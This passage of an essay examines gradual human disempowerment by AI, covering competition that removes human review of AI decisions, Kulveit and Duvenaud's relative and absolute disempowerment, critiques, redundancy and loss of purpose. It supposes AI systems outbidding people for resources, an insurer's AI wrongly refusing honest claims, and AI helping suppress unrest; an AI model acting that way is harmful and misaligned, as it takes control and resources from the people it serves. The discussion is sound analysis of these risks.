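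Competition could bring this about even if nobody wanted it. Suppose one insurer has examiners review every refused claim, and its rival lets the AI decide. The rival is faster and cheaper, so unless the examiners make the decisions more accurate, the first insurer has to follow it or lose customers. But those examiners might have been the only people who could notice that the AI was refusing honest claims. Countries face similar pressure if their rivals use AI to plan their economies and run their armies.

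Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people live well but have less and less say over an economy that mostly serves other purposes. In "absolute disempowerment", they can't reliably get food, land or energy, because AI systems outbid them. David Duvenaud, a co-author, expects a comfortable period to come first. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he imagines people living in luxury until the machine economy runs short of land or power. The rest of society might then consider it "criminally decadent" to let one family occupy an acre.

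Redistribution would replace lost wages, but it might further reduce people's influence. At present a government depends on its citizens for taxes. If it instead taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the citizens would depend on the government. Duvenaud adds that when people live on a fixed amount of public money, one person can get more only if others get less, though he admits that people might instead persuade the government to increase the total. Without jobs, they would also have plenty of time to protest, and governments might respond by restricting their freedom.

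### Pensioners and shareholders

Pensioners and shareholders receive money and keep the right to vote without working, so perhaps everyone could. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique posted on the Alignment Forum, argues that when wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax most of it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, argues that people could tax companies that hold assets for AI systems, and would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

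Duvenaud answers with the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. English kings, once powerful, became figureheads. These examples show that formal ownership and authority can stop bringing wealth and power. But the people who took that power, often by force, had interests of their own, and AI systems that faithfully served their owners would not. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, but he concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever.

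Pensioners are also a weak precedent. They live among workers who expect to retire one day, in states that need those workers' cooperation. Shareholders rely on courts and police officers to enforce their rights. We don't know how well pensions and shares would hold up in a country where hardly anyone was needed. People who lived entirely on dividends or public payments would have no wages to live on if that income stopped.

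The Alignment Forum critique rates the disempowerment of everyone, despite well-aligned AI, as about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power, with a few people holding nearly all of it. Its author asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose control if they had truthful AI systems to warn them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that leaders who insist on understanding every decision may lose to competitors who don't. That seems less convincing when only a few governments and companies have to reach an agreement. The dispute hardly matters for everyone outside that small group, because they lose their influence either way.

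### Delegating without losing control

People already hand decisions to doctors, pilots and fund managers without feeling powerless. According to the critique, refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because the AI might pursue people's interests better than they could themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

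How serious the loss is depends on whether people can take decisions back from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it, so dependence alone isn't enough. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can go back to the old system next week, but a country whose laws nobody can understand without AI would find it much harder to change course.

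The critique also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and criticises these scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise, resist and perhaps change direction abruptly. Such resistance would make a smooth decline less likely, but it might not succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest.

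Resistance would probably work best early on. Strikes put pressure on employers by stopping production, so they won't work once production no longer depends on the strikers. If people wait until their loss of influence is obvious, they may already have lost one of their main ways of opposing it. It therefore makes sense to track people's influence before there is a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are to understand. They also say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence.

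### Purpose: what keeps its worth when a machine does it better?

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that most people would be better off without paid work if they had enough to live on. He is more worried about automation in the rest of life, because it could break the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. Someone who devotes her life to curing a disease may find little satisfaction in the work if a machine would have found the cure years earlier.

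In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) makes a similar distinction between "shallow" redundancy, in which people no longer have to work for a living, and "deep" redundancy, in which much of what they do in their free time also loses its practical purpose. For example, if a pill worked better than running for staying healthy, a man would no longer have a medical reason to run, but he could still run because he enjoys it.

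Danaher considers whether people should respond by merging with technology to remain useful or by building their lives around games and other pursuits that don't have to be useful. He prefers the life of games and draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Bostrom also thinks people could adopt artificial purposes of this kind, and that pleasure, rich experiences and shared traditions would keep much of their value.

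Chess players have tried both of Danaher's options. Those who play in person don't use engines, and their games still have winners and losers almost thirty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A win at the local club means as much as it did before, because the aim was always to beat another person who was also playing without help, not to produce the best possible moves.

Correspondence chess players began using chess engines to help choose their moves. For some years they could still find moves that the engines had missed, but now nearly every top-level game is a draw. Those who played to discover something new about chess have lost much of that purpose, while those who enjoy spending several days on a difficult position still have their reason to play.

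So people can keep doing an activity that a machine does better if they value the effort or the contest, but a contest may also need a rule that excludes the machine. Many useful activities can't have such a rule. Refusing an engine's help makes a chess game worth playing, but a doctor who refuses a better diagnosis for the sake of the challenge puts her patient at risk. She could still diagnose imaginary patients as a puzzle, but that wouldn't give her the satisfaction of having cured someone.

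The value of some activities depends on who does them. A child may want his own father to read to him even if a machine reads better, and a friend's hospital visit matters because the friend chose to come. People would still need each other for these things even if AI systems no longer needed people.

Chess is an encouraging but easy example, because few players ever thought the world depended on their games, and most could feel useful at work or at home. We can learn little from it about a nurse or an engineer whose self-worth came from other people relying on her. She might learn to enjoy games as much as a chess player does and still miss being needed.

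### What follows from redundancy at work

Of the three losses, only part of the loss of purpose follows directly from people becoming redundant. If people add nothing to a task, they can no longer find purpose in improving its result. But their lives would have no purpose at all only if nothing else could provide one, and chess players are evidence that something else can.

The claim that people would lose their influence also depends on a further assumption. Workers who add nothing lose the power to disrupt production by striking, but they lose all their influence only if votes, ownership and law can't protect them without that power. The claim that people would lose their safety depends on the most assumptions. AI systems would have to manage without people in mines and power stations as well as offices, and the systems or their controllers would need both a reason to harm people and the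 power to get away with it.
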